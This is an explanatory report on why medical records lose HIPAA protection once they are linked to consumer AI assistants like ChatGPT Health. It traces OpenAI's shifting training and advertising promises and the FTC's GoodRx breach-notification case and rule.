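# Medical records in general-purpose AI assistants: what HIPAA, the FTC and the FDA cover and what they leave out

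## How a medical record leaves the protection of HIPAA

A record-connected assistant is a general-purpose AI chatbot that can read a user's medical records, either through a link to the hospitals and clinics that hold them or from files the user uploads. The two best-known linked products in the United States launched in January 2026. OpenAI released ChatGPT Health, a separate space within ChatGPT, on January 7. Four days later, Anthropic released Claude for Healthcare, which includes a way for subscribers to connect their records to its chatbot, Claude. People use such products to understand lab results, prepare for a doctor's appointment or compare insurance plans. The law firm Epstein Becker Green reviewed both launches and warned that HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, does not typically apply to consumer products like these.

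HIPAA is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996, together with the rules that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has issued under it. Whether it applies depends on which organization holds the information, and almost not at all on how sensitive the information is. Many patients assume instead that HIPAA follows their medical information wherever it goes. A record can therefore lose its HIPAA protection when it moves to another organization, even if its contents stay the same. With a record-connected assistant, this happens because the patient asks for the transfer.

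### Whom HIPAA binds

The current HIPAA rules, as set out in eCFR's *Applicability*, list three kinds of "covered entities." The first is health plans, including private insurers, employers' plans, Medicare and Medicaid. The second is clearinghouses, which convert billing data from one format to another. The third is health care providers, but only those who send health information electronically as part of a standard transaction such as an insurance claim. A doctor who takes only cash and never bills an insurer electronically can therefore fall outside HIPAA altogether, however sensitive the patients' records are.

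HIPAA's rules also apply to business associates, which are contractors that create, receive, maintain or transmit patient data on behalf of a covered entity, such as billing companies, cloud hosts and vendors of hospital record software. HIPAA binds these contractors only for that work, not for their other business.

These organizations must protect "protected health information," which is information that identifies a person, or reasonably could, and relates to the person's health, care or payment for care, when a covered entity or business associate holds or transmits it. Because the definition depends on who holds the information, it covers a clinic's receipt for a flu shot but not a diary of HIV treatment that someone keeps in a notes app.

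HHS could not bring consumer chatbots under HIPAA as a class without an act of Congress. In its commentary on the original privacy rule, which Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Regulations* reproduces, the department acknowledged that many entities outside the rule use and disclose identifiable health information, but said that "our jurisdiction under the statute is limited" to health plans, clearinghouses and providers who use the standard transactions.

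### What the rules require

Under HIPAA's Privacy Rule, a covered entity may use or disclose protected health information only for purposes the rule permits. It does not need the patient's permission for treatment, payment, "health care operations" (which include quality reviews and staff training), or certain public purposes such as reporting infectious diseases. Most other uses, including most marketing and any sale of the data, require the patient's signed authorization. Outside treatment, staff must generally use or share only the minimum information necessary for the task. Patients also have the right to receive a notice of the organization's privacy practices, see and copy their records, ask for corrections, and get a list of certain disclosures.

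The Security Rule requires organizations to protect electronic records by analyzing the risks to their systems, limiting who can log in, recording who looked at what, training their staff, and either encrypting data or documenting why another safeguard is reasonable. Under the Breach Notification Rule, a covered entity that discovers a breach of unsecured records must tell the affected patients without unreasonable delay and within 60 days. It must also tell HHS and, if the breach affects more than 500 residents of a state, the local media. A business associate must report its own breaches to the covered entity.

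Under HIPAA, a hospital must sign a business associate agreement with a contractor before giving it patient data. The agreement lists what the contractor may do with the data, forbids everything else, and requires safeguards. The contractor must also hold any subcontractors to the same restrictions and return or destroy the data when the contract ends, if feasible. Since Congress amended the law in 2009, HHS can also penalize the contractor directly. HHS's Office for Civil Rights and the state attorneys general enforce these rules, but HIPAA gives patients no right to sue.

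### From the hospital to the app

The transfer to an assistant begins with the patient's right of access under HIPAA. On request, a covered entity must give patients copies of their records, in the form and format they ask for if it can readily produce them that way. The deadline is 30 days, with one possible extension, but a new HHS rule shortens it to 15 days. HHS published the rule on November 19, 2026, and it takes effect on January 19, 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a Government Accountability Office report to Congress. Covered entities then have another 180 days to comply, until July 2027, so the 30-day limit still applies in December 2026.

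HHS occasionally punishes organizations that withhold records. *Record Access Remains an Issue* (Fisher, 2026) describes a settlement with the company Azul Vision, announced on August 27, as the first right-of-access settlement of the year. It also notes that the Office for Civil Rights had been reaching settlements at a considerably slower pace.

According to Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, the new rule also makes transfers to a "personal health application" free and defines such an application as a consumer-directed one that no covered entity or business associate manages. Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026) adds that the patient's right of access now includes receiving records through the app. This affects what patients can be charged and which records they can have sent. In 2020 a federal court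 ruled, in *Ciox Health v. Azar*, that patients could direct a provider to send a third party only electronic copies from an electronic health record, and that the limit on fees for patients' own copies did not apply to those requests. If delivery to the app counts as delivery to the patient, much of that difficulty goes away. Kristen Valdes, who runs the health data company b.well Connected Health, welcomed the change and called a request for delivery to an app a "first party request."

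So the rule makes it faster and cheaper for a record to leave HIPAA's protection, and it defines the app as outside HIPAA.

A legal right to records would be of little use to a chatbot if hospitals provided only paper copies. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 addressed this by requiring developers who want federal certification for their record software to offer interfaces through which other programs can get the data "without special effort." HHS later settled on a common technical standard, called FHIR. Medicare's payment rules push hospitals toward certified software, so most have such an interface.

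In outline, the patient picks a hospital from a list in the app and logs in on that hospital's own page, so the app never sees the password. Once the patient approves the request, the hospital's server issues the app a token, a string of characters that grants limited access. The app uses the token to retrieve structured data. A blood test, for example, arrives as a code for the test, a number, a unit and a reference range, which software can read far more reliably than a scanned page.

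The Cures Act also forbids "information blocking," which means practices likely to interfere with access to electronic health information, with some exceptions. The ban applies to providers, developers of certified software and the networks that exchange records. Fenwick's *HHS's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* lists a proposal to expand certification of the interfaces and revise the information-blocking rules.

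OpenAI and Anthropic both rely at least partly on outside services to connect to medical records. ChatGPT Health gets records through b.well, and Claude users can connect theirs through a similar service, HealthEx. Valdes's family shows why these services exist. Her daughter has a rare disease and doctors in several states, and Valdes told a conference in November 2026 that keeping up with her daughter's care had meant dealing with over 40 separate portals.

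The intermediary is a business associate if it fetches records for a hospital, but not if it fetches them for the patient, because HHS takes the view that helping a patient get records at the patient's request does not by itself create a business associate relationship. Health Data Management points out that one technology company may offer both services, and that the nature of the request affects how a hospital should handle it. A patient looking at a consent screen will have trouble telling which service the company is providing.

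The law firm Rivkin Radler states in *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health, Connecting Medical Records to Conversational AI* that HIPAA does not apply once the record reaches ChatGPT Health, because OpenAI is neither a covered entity nor a business associate for that product. HIPAA does not bind patients either, so the copy also loses protection when a patient skips the interface, downloads a PDF from the hospital's portal and uploads it.

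### Whether the hospital answers for the app

According to HHS guidance last reviewed in May 2025, once an app chosen by the patient has received the data, "the information is no longer subject to the protections of the HIPAA Rules," provided that the app is neither a covered entity nor a business associate. The hospital is not liable for what the app does next and has no HIPAA responsibilities if the app later suffers a breach. The same is true of the vendor of the hospital's record software, even if it owns the app, as long as it does not offer the app to, through or on behalf of the hospital.

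The hospital also may not refuse a patient's request because it distrusts the app. For example, HHS says it cannot refuse on the ground that the app will share the patient's data for research or does not encrypt the data it stores. The hospital can do little more than warn the patient. HHS suggests that it consider explaining the risks the first time a patient wants records sent by an insecure method.

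One argument for being this strict is that hospitals and software vendors have commercial reasons to keep patient data to themselves, and a power to vet apps for privacy would give them a respectable excuse to refuse to share it. But this leaves patients to judge an app's security and business model without the hospital's expertise, just as HIPAA stops applying.

HIPAA still applies if the hospital supplied the app. An app that a developer built for a hospital, or that the hospital provides to its patients, handles data on the hospital's behalf. The developer is then a business associate and needs an agreement with the hospital, which may be liable for an improper disclosure.

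### One blood test, two readers

Suppose a patient's hemoglobin A1c, a measure of average blood sugar over the past few months, is 6.8 percent, above the 6.5 percent threshold doctors commonly use to diagnose diabetes. The hospital stores the result in its record system, where both the hospital and the software vendor must follow HIPAA.

On the first route, the hospital uses an AI tool to draft a plain-language explanation for the doctor to check. The tool might come from OpenAI itself, which sells hospitals a separate product, ChatGPT for Healthcare, with options for HIPAA compliance. The hospital signs a business associate agreement before sending any data, and the AI company becomes a business associate. The hospital needs a permitted purpose to send the result to the tool, and treatment is one. As EPIC's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) stress, adding AI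 to a medical practice does not change the rules on permitted uses. While the company holds the result, the Security Rule applies to it directly, and it may train its own models on the data only if the agreement and the Privacy Rule both allow that. If an intruder copies the result, the company must tell the hospital, and the hospital must tell the patient. When the contract ends, the company returns or destroys the data if feasible.

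HIPAA also stops applying to data once an organization has de-identified it by one of the approved methods, according to EPIC, a privacy advocacy group. If a contractor's agreement lets it remove the identifiers, HIPAA then doesn't restrict how the contractor uses the remaining data.

On the second route, the patient connects the hospital's records to ChatGPT Health and asks what 6.8 percent means. HIPAA requires the hospital to hand over the result, and the Cures Act forbids it from obstructing the transfer. Once the hospital delivers that copy, it is no longer responsible for it. The intermediary acts for the patient, so HIPAA does not bind it. OpenAI receives the same number it would have received from the hospital and may well run it through a similar model, but it owes the patient none of the HIPAA duties described in the previous paragraphs. HIPAA does not restrict its use of the result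 to the government's list of permitted purposes, and no business associate agreement limits what it may do. If an intruder copies the result, HIPAA's 60-day notification deadline does not apply.

The company's own terms are the main protection for that copy. Epstein Becker Green calls these safeguards voluntary and contractual, but adds that federal consumer protection law and state privacy law may still apply. Rivkin Radler's description of them as internal policy instead of regulatory mandate therefore goes a little too far. Epstein Becker Green also mentions subpoenas, a risk it thinks few consumers appreciate. Courts can reach hospital records too. But when a lawyer in a civil suit sends a hospital a subpoena without a judge's order, HIPAA bars the hospital from releasing the records until it receives assurance that reasonable efforts have been made to notify the patient or secure a protective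 order. HIPAA doesn't require this of a chatbot company.

The hospital's copy stays under HIPAA for as long as the hospital keeps it. If the patient sends the chatbot's explanation to the doctor through the portal, the doctor's copy of that explanation also becomes protected health information. HIPAA does not address, on either route, whether the explanation of the 6.8 percent figure was sound.

Under HIPAA, HHS can penalize hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but not the app that the patient chose. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers or fail to report certain breaches. It revised its rule on reporting breaches in 2024 and relied on that rule when it withdrew its 2021 statement on health apps (*Rescission of Policy Statement*). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device, and it has not treated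 general-purpose assistants as devices. States add their own rules, as Horowitz (2026) notes in *Who oversees digital health?*, and some of those rules cover health data that HIPAA leaves out.

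## ChatGPT Health and similar products: what they collect and what they promise

OpenAI's own rules largely determine what happens to a hospital record once it reaches ChatGPT, and the company has changed them several times since January 2026. Patients who connected a hospital account in the summer did so under a promise about AI training that OpenAI has since withdrawn.

OpenAI announced the product on January 7 in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) and opened it first to a small group from a waitlist. On July 23 it began offering the product to adults across the United States, on free and paid plans, under the name Health in ChatGPT. The company reported in January that over 230 million people worldwide asked ChatGPT about health every week, and gave a figure of more than 300 million in its July announcement, *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). Both figures include everyone who asks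 a health question, and neither announcement gives the number of people who have connected a record, which is probably far smaller.

In the spring, OpenAI wrote on a help page, *What is ChatGPT Health?*, that "HIPAA does not apply to consumer health products like ChatGPT Health." On the current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*, the company adds that it offers no business associate agreement for the product, and it directs hospitals and doctors to ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians.

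### What ChatGPT receives

Hospital records come through b.well. Users can also link Apple Health on iPhones or Health Connect on Android phones, which gather fitness and health readings, as well as the testing company Function Health and Amazon's clinic chain, One Medical.

Hospitals can send ChatGPT anything in a person's medical record. OpenAI listed lab results, visit summaries and clinical history, and advised people to connect their records only if they were comfortable with ChatGPT having all of it. The *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), which OpenAI last updated on November 19, adds prescriptions and vital signs. It also covers what people type about their symptoms, the medications they take, the care they have looked for, and the health history of their relatives, who may not know that anyone has told ChatGPT about them.

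ChatGPT also keeps syncing after the first transfer, and it can send an unprompted update when a new record comes in or when it detects a trend in the user's readings. Someone who agreed to share a cholesterol test in July has also agreed to share whatever the same hospital files in November, unless they disconnect.

Users can correct the list of conditions and medications that ChatGPT keeps for them. OpenAI encourages this because a hospital's list may still show a drug that the patient has stopped taking. ChatGPT cannot change the hospital's record, so the two lists can differ after a correction.

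OpenAI limited the July launch to people aged 18 and over. According to the current help page, parents can switch off Health for a linked teenager's account, which suggests that some teenagers now have access. Switching it off deletes the synced data but not the teenager's existing chats.

### From a separate space to every conversation

In the January version, ChatGPT kept medical records in a separate health space with its own conversations, files and "memories," the notes ChatGPT keeps about a user and uses later. Health answers could use information from ordinary chats, such as one about a recent house move, but ordinary chats could not use anything from the health space. OpenAI presented the separation as a privacy protection and said ChatGPT would suggest moving to the health space when someone raised a medical question elsewhere.

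In July OpenAI reported that, among people with access to the separate health space, more than 70 percent of health-related conversations had taken place outside it. The company called moving to that space "an unnecessary step" and dropped the separation. ChatGPT can now use a connected record in any conversation, for example to allow for a food allergy when it suggests a restaurant. This is convenient, but it brings medical details into conversations that the user did not start for a medical reason.

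Users who prefer the old arrangement can partly recreate it by setting up a "project," a folder of related conversations, and confining its memories to that folder. ChatGPT can still use their medical records in other conversations if their permission settings allow it.

At the July launch, ChatGPT asked before each use of connected records unless the user had chosen to always allow it. On September 14, OpenAI changed the default for new connections, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). ChatGPT now uses the records whenever they seem relevant and asks only before a sensitive action, such as emailing a running partner a training plan based on the data. OpenAI's reason was that more than 70 percent of Health users had already turned the requests off. That is decent evidence that people found the requests annoying, but those users had seen the requests before deciding, while a new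 user who never opens the settings menu won't see them for ordinary uses of the records.

OpenAI is now extending Health to "dots," agents it introduced in late September that keep working toward a user's goals between conversations. Some dots can text their users through Linq, an outside messaging company, so a health answer sent by text would also pass through Linq's systems.

### Training and advertising

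The largest change concerns training. In July OpenAI promised not to train its foundation models, the large general models behind ChatGPT, on connected records or on conversations that used those records, "regardless of the model-training setting you choose for ChatGPT." The promise was still on OpenAI's help page in early November.

Under the notice of November 19, OpenAI still does not train on the synced records themselves. Depending on the user's settings, it may now train on conversations that refer to those records and on content derived from them. The company says this will help make ChatGPT "a more capable health assistant."

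A conversation about a medical record can contain the same information as the record, but OpenAI treats the two differently. The hospital's entry for the patient's hemoglobin A1c of 6.8 percent is synced data, which OpenAI keeps out of training. When ChatGPT explains that 6.8 percent is above the usual threshold for diabetes, its explanation contains the same result, and OpenAI may train on that explanation unless the patient has switched the setting off. OpenAI said in January that it trains its models not to retain personal information from chats. If that works, a model is less likely to repeat someone's test result to a stranger, but it doesn't restore the choice OpenAI made for every user in its July promise.

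OpenAI does not state in the notice whether the change applies to earlier conversations, such as a chat about a biopsy from August, when the company ruled out using such chats for training.

OpenAI's promise about advertising also narrowed, though less noticeably. In the spring the company said that it did not use health conversations, memories or files for ads, and in July it repeated the promise for connected records and the conversations that used them. The November notice and the current help page rule out ad targeting only for the synced data. Neither mentions conversations about that data in connection with ads. The omission does not show that OpenAI targets ads with those conversations, and it may be a side effect of rewriting the passage on training, but OpenAI does have an advertising business. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI privacy policy*, a page that tracks changes to the company's terms,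 records that the policy now expressly covers collecting the ad history and interests of people on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan.

| | Early 2026 | July 2026 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where ChatGPT can use connected records | Separate health space only | Any conversation | Any conversation; dots being added |
| Permission for each use | Automatic within the health space | ChatGPT asks by default | For new connections, ChatGPT asks by default only before sensitive actions |
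| Training on the records | No | No | No |
| Training on conversations that use them | No | No, whatever the user's setting | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Ad targeting based on the records | No | No | No |
| Ad targeting based on those conversations | No | No | No explicit promise in the health notice or help page |

### Where OpenAI makes each promise

Some of these commitments are in the Health Privacy Notice, the closest thing the product has to a formal statement of rules. In it, OpenAI says that it does not sell users' personal data, train on synced records or use those records to target ads. OpenAI also says that users can disconnect a source, delete conversations and memories, and request an export or deletion of their data.

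OpenAI makes other commitments in announcements and help pages but not in that notice. They include extra encryption for connected data, deletion of synced records within 30 days after the user disconnects a source, and additional checks before ChatGPT passes health information to another connected service. OpenAI also says that it tests those checks by having people try to defeat them, and that ChatGPT does not create memories directly from synced records.

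OpenAI can change any of this on its own. It reserves the right to update the notice "from time to time," and says only that it "may" email or notify users about material changes. The cases against BetterHelp and Hims & Hers help show how far the FTC can hold a company to its earlier statements.

OpenAI encrypts conversations in storage and as they travel over the internet, which protects them from someone who steals a disk or taps a connection. But ChatGPT has to read a record to answer questions about it, so OpenAI must be able to decrypt it. This encryption therefore does not keep the data from OpenAI, or from anyone who can legally compel OpenAI to produce it.

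Deletion takes several steps. Disconnecting a hospital starts the 30-day deletion period for the synced records, but anything ChatGPT has already repeated in a conversation remains until the user deletes that conversation. The user also has to delete memories, and deleting a conversation does not disconnect the hospital. In the spring, OpenAI also told users that disconnecting their medical records would delete them from b.well. On its current help page, OpenAI promises deletion only from "OpenAI's systems" and does not mention b.well, though the company may well still delete both copies.

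### Records pasted into an ordinary chat

Many people upload a PDF from their hospital's portal or paste in a paragraph from a doctor's letter instead of connecting an account. The special rule against training covers only data that arrives through a connected account, so OpenAI's ordinary settings apply to the PDF, even when it contains the same blood test results as the connected record.

Those settings allow training by default. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), a post on a blog critical of AI, explains that to opt out, users of the consumer product have to turn off the "Improve the model for everyone" setting or file a request through OpenAI's privacy portal. OpenAI says either is enough. Opting out does not affect data the company has already used. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default.

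The same post describes a September discussion on the forum Hacker News in which users said they had found the setting switched back on after an app update or a change of plan. Several users in the European Union said theirs had stayed off. OpenAI says it respects opt-outs. Forum posts are weak evidence of a fault, since people misremember settings and those who had no problem rarely post. Still, the setting is worth checking after an update for someone who has uploaded a psychiatric history, since doing so takes little effort.

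Until November, linking medical records to ChatGPT had a clear privacy advantage over pasting them, because OpenAI had promised not to train on the resulting conversation, whatever the user's training setting. Now that setting applies to conversations about both linked and pasted records. Linking still keeps the original record out of training and adds some encryption, but it also gives ChatGPT a much larger file than the single page a person might have pasted. For a question about one test result, pasting that result with the training setting off may expose less.

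### Courts, police and opponents in a lawsuit

OpenAI reserves the right to disclose personal data when the law requires it, or when the company believes in good faith that it does. It may also disclose data without a legal demand, for example to protect the safety of users or the public, or its own rights and property.

Police and prosecutors can seek a search warrant for the contents of an account, but a judge must first find probable cause. An opponent in a civil lawsuit can more simply demand the conversations from the user, because parties to a US lawsuit must generally hand over relevant documents they control, including chat histories. A man who sues over a back injury, for example, may have to produce a conversation in which he asked ChatGPT about an old scan of his spine. Getting that conversation from OpenAI could be harder. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 forbids certain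 communications and storage services from giving the contents of messages to private litigants, but Congress wrote it long before chatbots existed, and how far it covers them is unsettled.

Courts can also override a deletion promise. In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had chosen to erase. The order came in a copyright suit by The New York Times and other publishers, to which the users were not parties. OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended in September 2025.

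Conversations with a doctor often have a further protection called privilege, which in most states lets patients keep confidential communications with their doctors out of evidence. Patients usually lose this protection when they put their own health at issue in a lawsuit. Federal courts generally do not recognize a privilege for doctors, although they have recognized one for psychotherapists since *Jaffee v. Redmond* in 1996.

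A chatbot is not a licensed professional, so these privileges do not ordinarily cover what someone tells it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged the problem in a podcast interview in July 2025 and said that conversations with AI should have comparable protection. Courts have shown little sign of providing it. In February 2026, in *United States v. Heppner*, a federal judge in New York refused to apply attorney-client privilege to documents that a criminal defendant had created with Claude. The judge reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose what users typed. A patient who claimed medical privilege for a chat would face both objections.

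This matters most for information that never reaches a medical record. A patient whose hospital record mentions only social drinking may tell a chatbot the actual number of drinks when asking whether a new prescription is safe with alcohol.

### Other assistants

Claude's record link runs through HealthEx, but b.well is behind several of the other products. Paubox's *ChatGPT Health launches nationwide but medical records not HIPAA protected* lists Google's health AI work, Perplexity Health and a Samsung project called "Kill the Clipboard" among the efforts that b.well supplies with data infrastructure. (Paubox sells HIPAA-compliant email, so it has a commercial interest in the contrast that its headline draws.)

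Patients choosing between assistants will therefore find more difference in the companies' rules on training, ads and deletion than in how they move the data. Because competing assistants rely on b.well, a serious security failure there could affect people who use any of them, most of whom have probably never heard of the company.

### What users gain and what critics fear

The case for these products starts with how badly the existing system serves patients, whose records sit in separate portals and are written for doctors and insurers. One early user, whom OpenAI identifies as Blake, a technical program manager, had several overlapping conditions. ChatGPT arranged the history into a timeline, explained the terms, and wrote summaries that Blake could give to a physical therapist. OpenAI chose this testimonial, so it isn't evidence of how often things go this well, but the need it describes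 is real. *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub* (Goldman, 2026) relays a higher-stakes story from the OpenAI executive Fidji Simo, who said ChatGPT had flagged a risky antibiotic. The safety tests are the place to look for how reliably assistants catch such problems.

A second argument for linking records is that many users were already sharing them. At the launch, Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) observed that the new features formalized the existing practice of uploading test results and asking about symptoms. Without a way to connect their records, these users would realistically paste them in, so a dedicated product with its own rules could make them safer.

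Privacy advocates object that the company sets those rules. Andrew Crawford of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Axios that it is "up to each company" to decide how it collects, uses, shares and stores health data. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at EPIC, told The Record that connecting records to ChatGPT removes their HIPAA protection, "which is dangerous," and that OpenAI is bound only by its own disclosures and promises. However, only the copy in ChatGPT loses HIPAA protection, not the provider's original. Her claim about what binds OpenAI also omits state laws such as Washington's My Health My Data Act, which OpenAI acknowledges may apply to some of this data.

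In July, EPIC excerpted a Startup Fortune article under the title *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026). The article warned that OpenAI could update its terms at any time. It also said that hospitals may not sell a diagnosis to an advertiser, whereas HIPAA does not restrict OpenAI. OpenAI says that it does not sell personal data, and nothing in its current texts suggests otherwise. The warning about changing terms soon proved right. OpenAI's promise never to train on conversations that used connected records, whatever the user's setting, lasted only from July 23 to November 19.

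## GoodRx: when sharing health data counts as a breach that must be reported

If a company outside HIPAA passes customers' health information to an advertiser without their permission, the FTC treats the transfer as a breach that the company must report, even if no one hacked the company. The agency first enforced this position in February 2023 against GoodRx, a California company that offers prescription discounts and online doctor's visits. It used the Health Breach Notification Rule, which it issued in 2009 for businesses outside HIPAA that offer people electronic records of their own health information. The rule's definitions also fit an AI assistant linked to a patient's hospital records quite well.

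### What GoodRx did

GoodRx got health information from its users and from pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that process prescription claims for insurers. The benefit managers confirmed when someone bought a drug with a GoodRx coupon. According to the FTC, more than 55 million people had visited or used GoodRx's website or apps since January 2017. Over the same period, the company promised never to share personal health information with advertisers or other third parties, but the FTC alleged that it shared users' prescriptions and health conditions with Facebook, Google and the advertising company Criteo, among others.

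Cesaratto explains in *FTC Brings Enforcement Action under FTC Act and Health Breach Notification Rule* that some of the data left through advertising trackers on GoodRx's websites and in its app. A tracker is code that a site's owner installs for an advertising company. When a visitor opens a page, the code sends that company a record of the visit, along with identifiers that can link it to a particular person. If the page is about a particular drug, its address alone can suggest that the visitor takes that drug.

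GoodRx also uploaded data deliberately. The FTC said that in August 2019 the company compiled lists of users who had bought certain medications, including drugs for heart disease and blood pressure. It sent their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising IDs to Facebook, which matched them to profiles so that GoodRx could show those users health-related ads. GoodRx also let the companies that received its data use it for their own purposes, such as research or better ad targeting.

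The FTC accused GoodRx of deception and unfairness under Section 5, partly for breaking its promise and partly for displaying a seal that falsely suggested it complied with HIPAA. It also accused GoodRx of violating the notification rule, because the company had not told its users, the FTC or the media about the disclosures. A consumer watchdog made the disclosures public in February 2020.

The Department of Justice filed the complaint for the FTC on February 1, 2023, together with a settlement that a federal court approved on February 17. Under the settlement, GoodRx paid a $1.5 million civil penalty for violating the notification rule. That is less than three cents for each person who had visited or used its services. The FTC generally can't obtain civil penalties for a first violation of Section 5, so it could not have fined GoodRx for the broken promise alone.

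The order also permanently bars GoodRx from sharing users' health information with outside companies for advertising. GoodRx needs users' express consent to share it for other purposes, and may not use manipulative design to get that consent. It had to inform users about the breaches, limit how long it keeps data, set up a privacy program, and tell the companies that received the data to delete it.

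GoodRx admitted no wrongdoing. In a response quoted in Popular Science's *GoodRx fined $1.5 million for allegedly selling users’ health data*, it called the matter "an old issue" that it had addressed almost three years earlier. It also disputed that the notification rule applied and called the FTC's use of it novel. Because the company settled, no judge decided whether the rule applied.

The FTC used the rule again in May 2023 against Easy Healthcare, which publishes the ovulation-tracking app Premom. Users entered details about their periods and fertility and could import data from services such as Apple Health. According to the FTC, the company disclosed health information to Google and the marketing analytics company AppsFlyer despite its privacy promises and without notifying anyone. Easy Healthcare settled for a $100,000 penalty.

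### What the rule requires

Congress created the duty in 2009, as part of the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act. Companies such as Google and Microsoft had begun to offer online services where people could store copies of their medical records, and HIPAA's breach rule did not cover them. Congress told the FTC to write a separate rule for these services. The agency did so that year but brought no case under the rule until GoodRx.

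The current version, the FTC's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024), applies mainly to a "vendor of personal health records," meaning a business outside HIPAA that offers or maintains such a record. A personal health record is an electronic record of identifiable health information about a person. It must have "the technical capacity to draw information from multiple sources" and be "managed, shared, and controlled by or primarily for the individual."

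A product qualifies based on what it can do, even if a particular user never turns the feature on. In the FTC's example, a depression app that can sync with a sleep monitor qualifies even for people who don't own a monitor. A feature still in beta testing counts too. Only one of the sources has to supply health information, so a diet app that also reads the user's phone calendar qualifies.

A "breach of security" is the acquisition of unsecured health information from such a record "without the authorization of the individual." A company can therefore cause a breach by choosing to share the data without that person's permission. If someone had unauthorized access to data, the FTC presumes that they acquired it unless the company has reliable evidence that they did not. Information is "unsecured" unless the company has encrypted or destroyed it by methods that HHS accepts.

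| Whom the vendor must tell | Which breaches | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Each affected US citizen or resident | All | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery |
| The FTC | 500 or more people | At the same time as the affected people |
| The FTC | Fewer than 500 people | In a yearly log, within 60 days of the end of the year |
| Prominent local media | 500 or more residents of a state | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery |

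The 60 days start when the company knew about the breach or reasonably should have known. The notice has to explain what happened, what kinds of information were involved, and what the person can do about it. The company must also identify whoever acquired the data, if it knows, though it may write just "a hacker" if naming them would be risky. A user of an app like GoodRx would therefore learn that Facebook had the data.

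A company that breaks the rule faces civil penalties, which the FTC said in 2021 could reach $43,792 per violation per day. The maximum rises with inflation. At the 2021 rate, the maximum penalty for a single violation would exceed the $1.5 million GoodRx paid after 35 days.

### The 2021 statement, the 2024 amendments and the 2026 withdrawal

The original rule did not mention apps. In September 2021 the FTC voted 3–2 to issue a policy statement, *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices*, which set out its view that the rule covered them anyway. The agency reasoned that the developer of a health app supplies health care services and is therefore a "health care provider" under the statute. It also said that a breach is "not limited to cybersecurity intrusions or nefarious behavior" and includes sharing data without the user's authorization.

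A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law but does not itself bind companies, so the FTC wrote its interpretation into the rule. Morrison Foerster's *FTC Issues Final Rule to Expand the Health Breach Notification Rule* reports that the commissioners adopted the amendments on April 26, 2024, by another 3–2 vote. The amendments took effect on July 29. The definition of a breach now expressly includes "an unauthorized disclosure," and the definition of health care services includes apps and websites that track symptoms, medications, sleep or diet.

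The two dissenters, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, argued that Congress had not given the FTC this much power. The statute defines health care providers as hospitals and similar institutions, providers of medical services, and "any other person furnishing health care services or supplies." The majority put app developers in the last group. Holyoak replied that a catch-all at the end of a list should cover only things similar to those before it, and a period tracker has little in common with a hospital. She also thought the majority's reasoning was circular. An app's data counts as health information because a provider received it, but the only provider is the developer, which counts as a provider because it offers the app.

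The majority answered that the second group already covers a vast range of medical services, so the last group would add nothing if it were limited to traditional providers. Both this argument and the circularity objection have merit, and a court could reasonably side with either. Two months after the vote, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. The FTC would therefore have to persuade a court that its reading is the best one.

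On September 9, 2026, the FTC withdrew the 2021 policy statement. By then Ferguson was its chairman and all its commissioners were Republicans. Law360's headline, *FTC Chucks Biden-Era Health App Breach Notification Rule*, gave the impression that the agency had repealed the rule itself. Johnson's (2026) headline, *FTC rescinds policy requiring health apps to notify customers after a breach*, correctly said that the FTC had rescinded a policy, but readers could still conclude that health apps no longer had to report breaches.

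The amended rule remains in force, so the companies it covers must still comply. The FTC said it withdrew the statement partly because the 2024 rulemaking had superseded it and partly because of the White House's deregulation agenda. To undo the amendments, the agency would have to propose a change and take public comment, and the 2009 statute would still require it to have a rule of some kind.

The withdrawal probably makes little legal difference to record-connected assistants, which launched well after the amendments took effect. It is harder to predict how eagerly the FTC will enforce the rule. Its chairman voted against the amendments, but in the withdrawal notice the FTC called protecting sensitive health information "a top priority" and pointed to its July 2026 case against Hims & Hers.

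### Which parts of an assistant the rule covers

The FTC illustrated the amended rule with symptom checkers, diet apps and fitness trackers, but not with a general-purpose chatbot. Applying the rule to an assistant therefore takes some inference, which is stronger for some features than for others.

The case for coverage is strongest for records linked from a hospital. When a patient connects a hospital to ChatGPT, the product holds identifiable lab results and prescriptions. It can draw them from several hospitals and Apple Health, and it keeps them for the patient, who can disconnect a source at any time. HIPAA does not bind OpenAI for this product, so the rule's exclusion for HIPAA organizations does not apply.

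The dissenters' objections matter much less here than they would for a period tracker. A hospital is a health care provider by any definition, and it created the records. The product draws health information from several sources in practice, so the FTC does not need to rely on an unused feature. Linked records are also closer to the services Congress had in mind in 2009 than GoodRx's coupons were.

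The FTC requires a product to relate "more than tangentially" to health before the company behind it counts as a vendor of personal health records. By the FTC's account, a general retailer does not become a vendor just because its app shows that a customer bought a pregnancy test, but it may become one if it promotes features of the app as health-related. OpenAI could object that ChatGPT is a general tool, but that objection looks weak because OpenAI promotes a feature called Health.

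Suppose the patient with the hemoglobin A1c of 6.8 percent uploads the lab report as a PDF to an ordinary chat and never links the hospital. The report is still identifiable health information that a provider created, but the chat history is less clearly a personal health record. People also use chats for recipes and cover letters, and a company could plausibly say that it maintains a log of conversations, much as an email service stores messages that may mention an illness.

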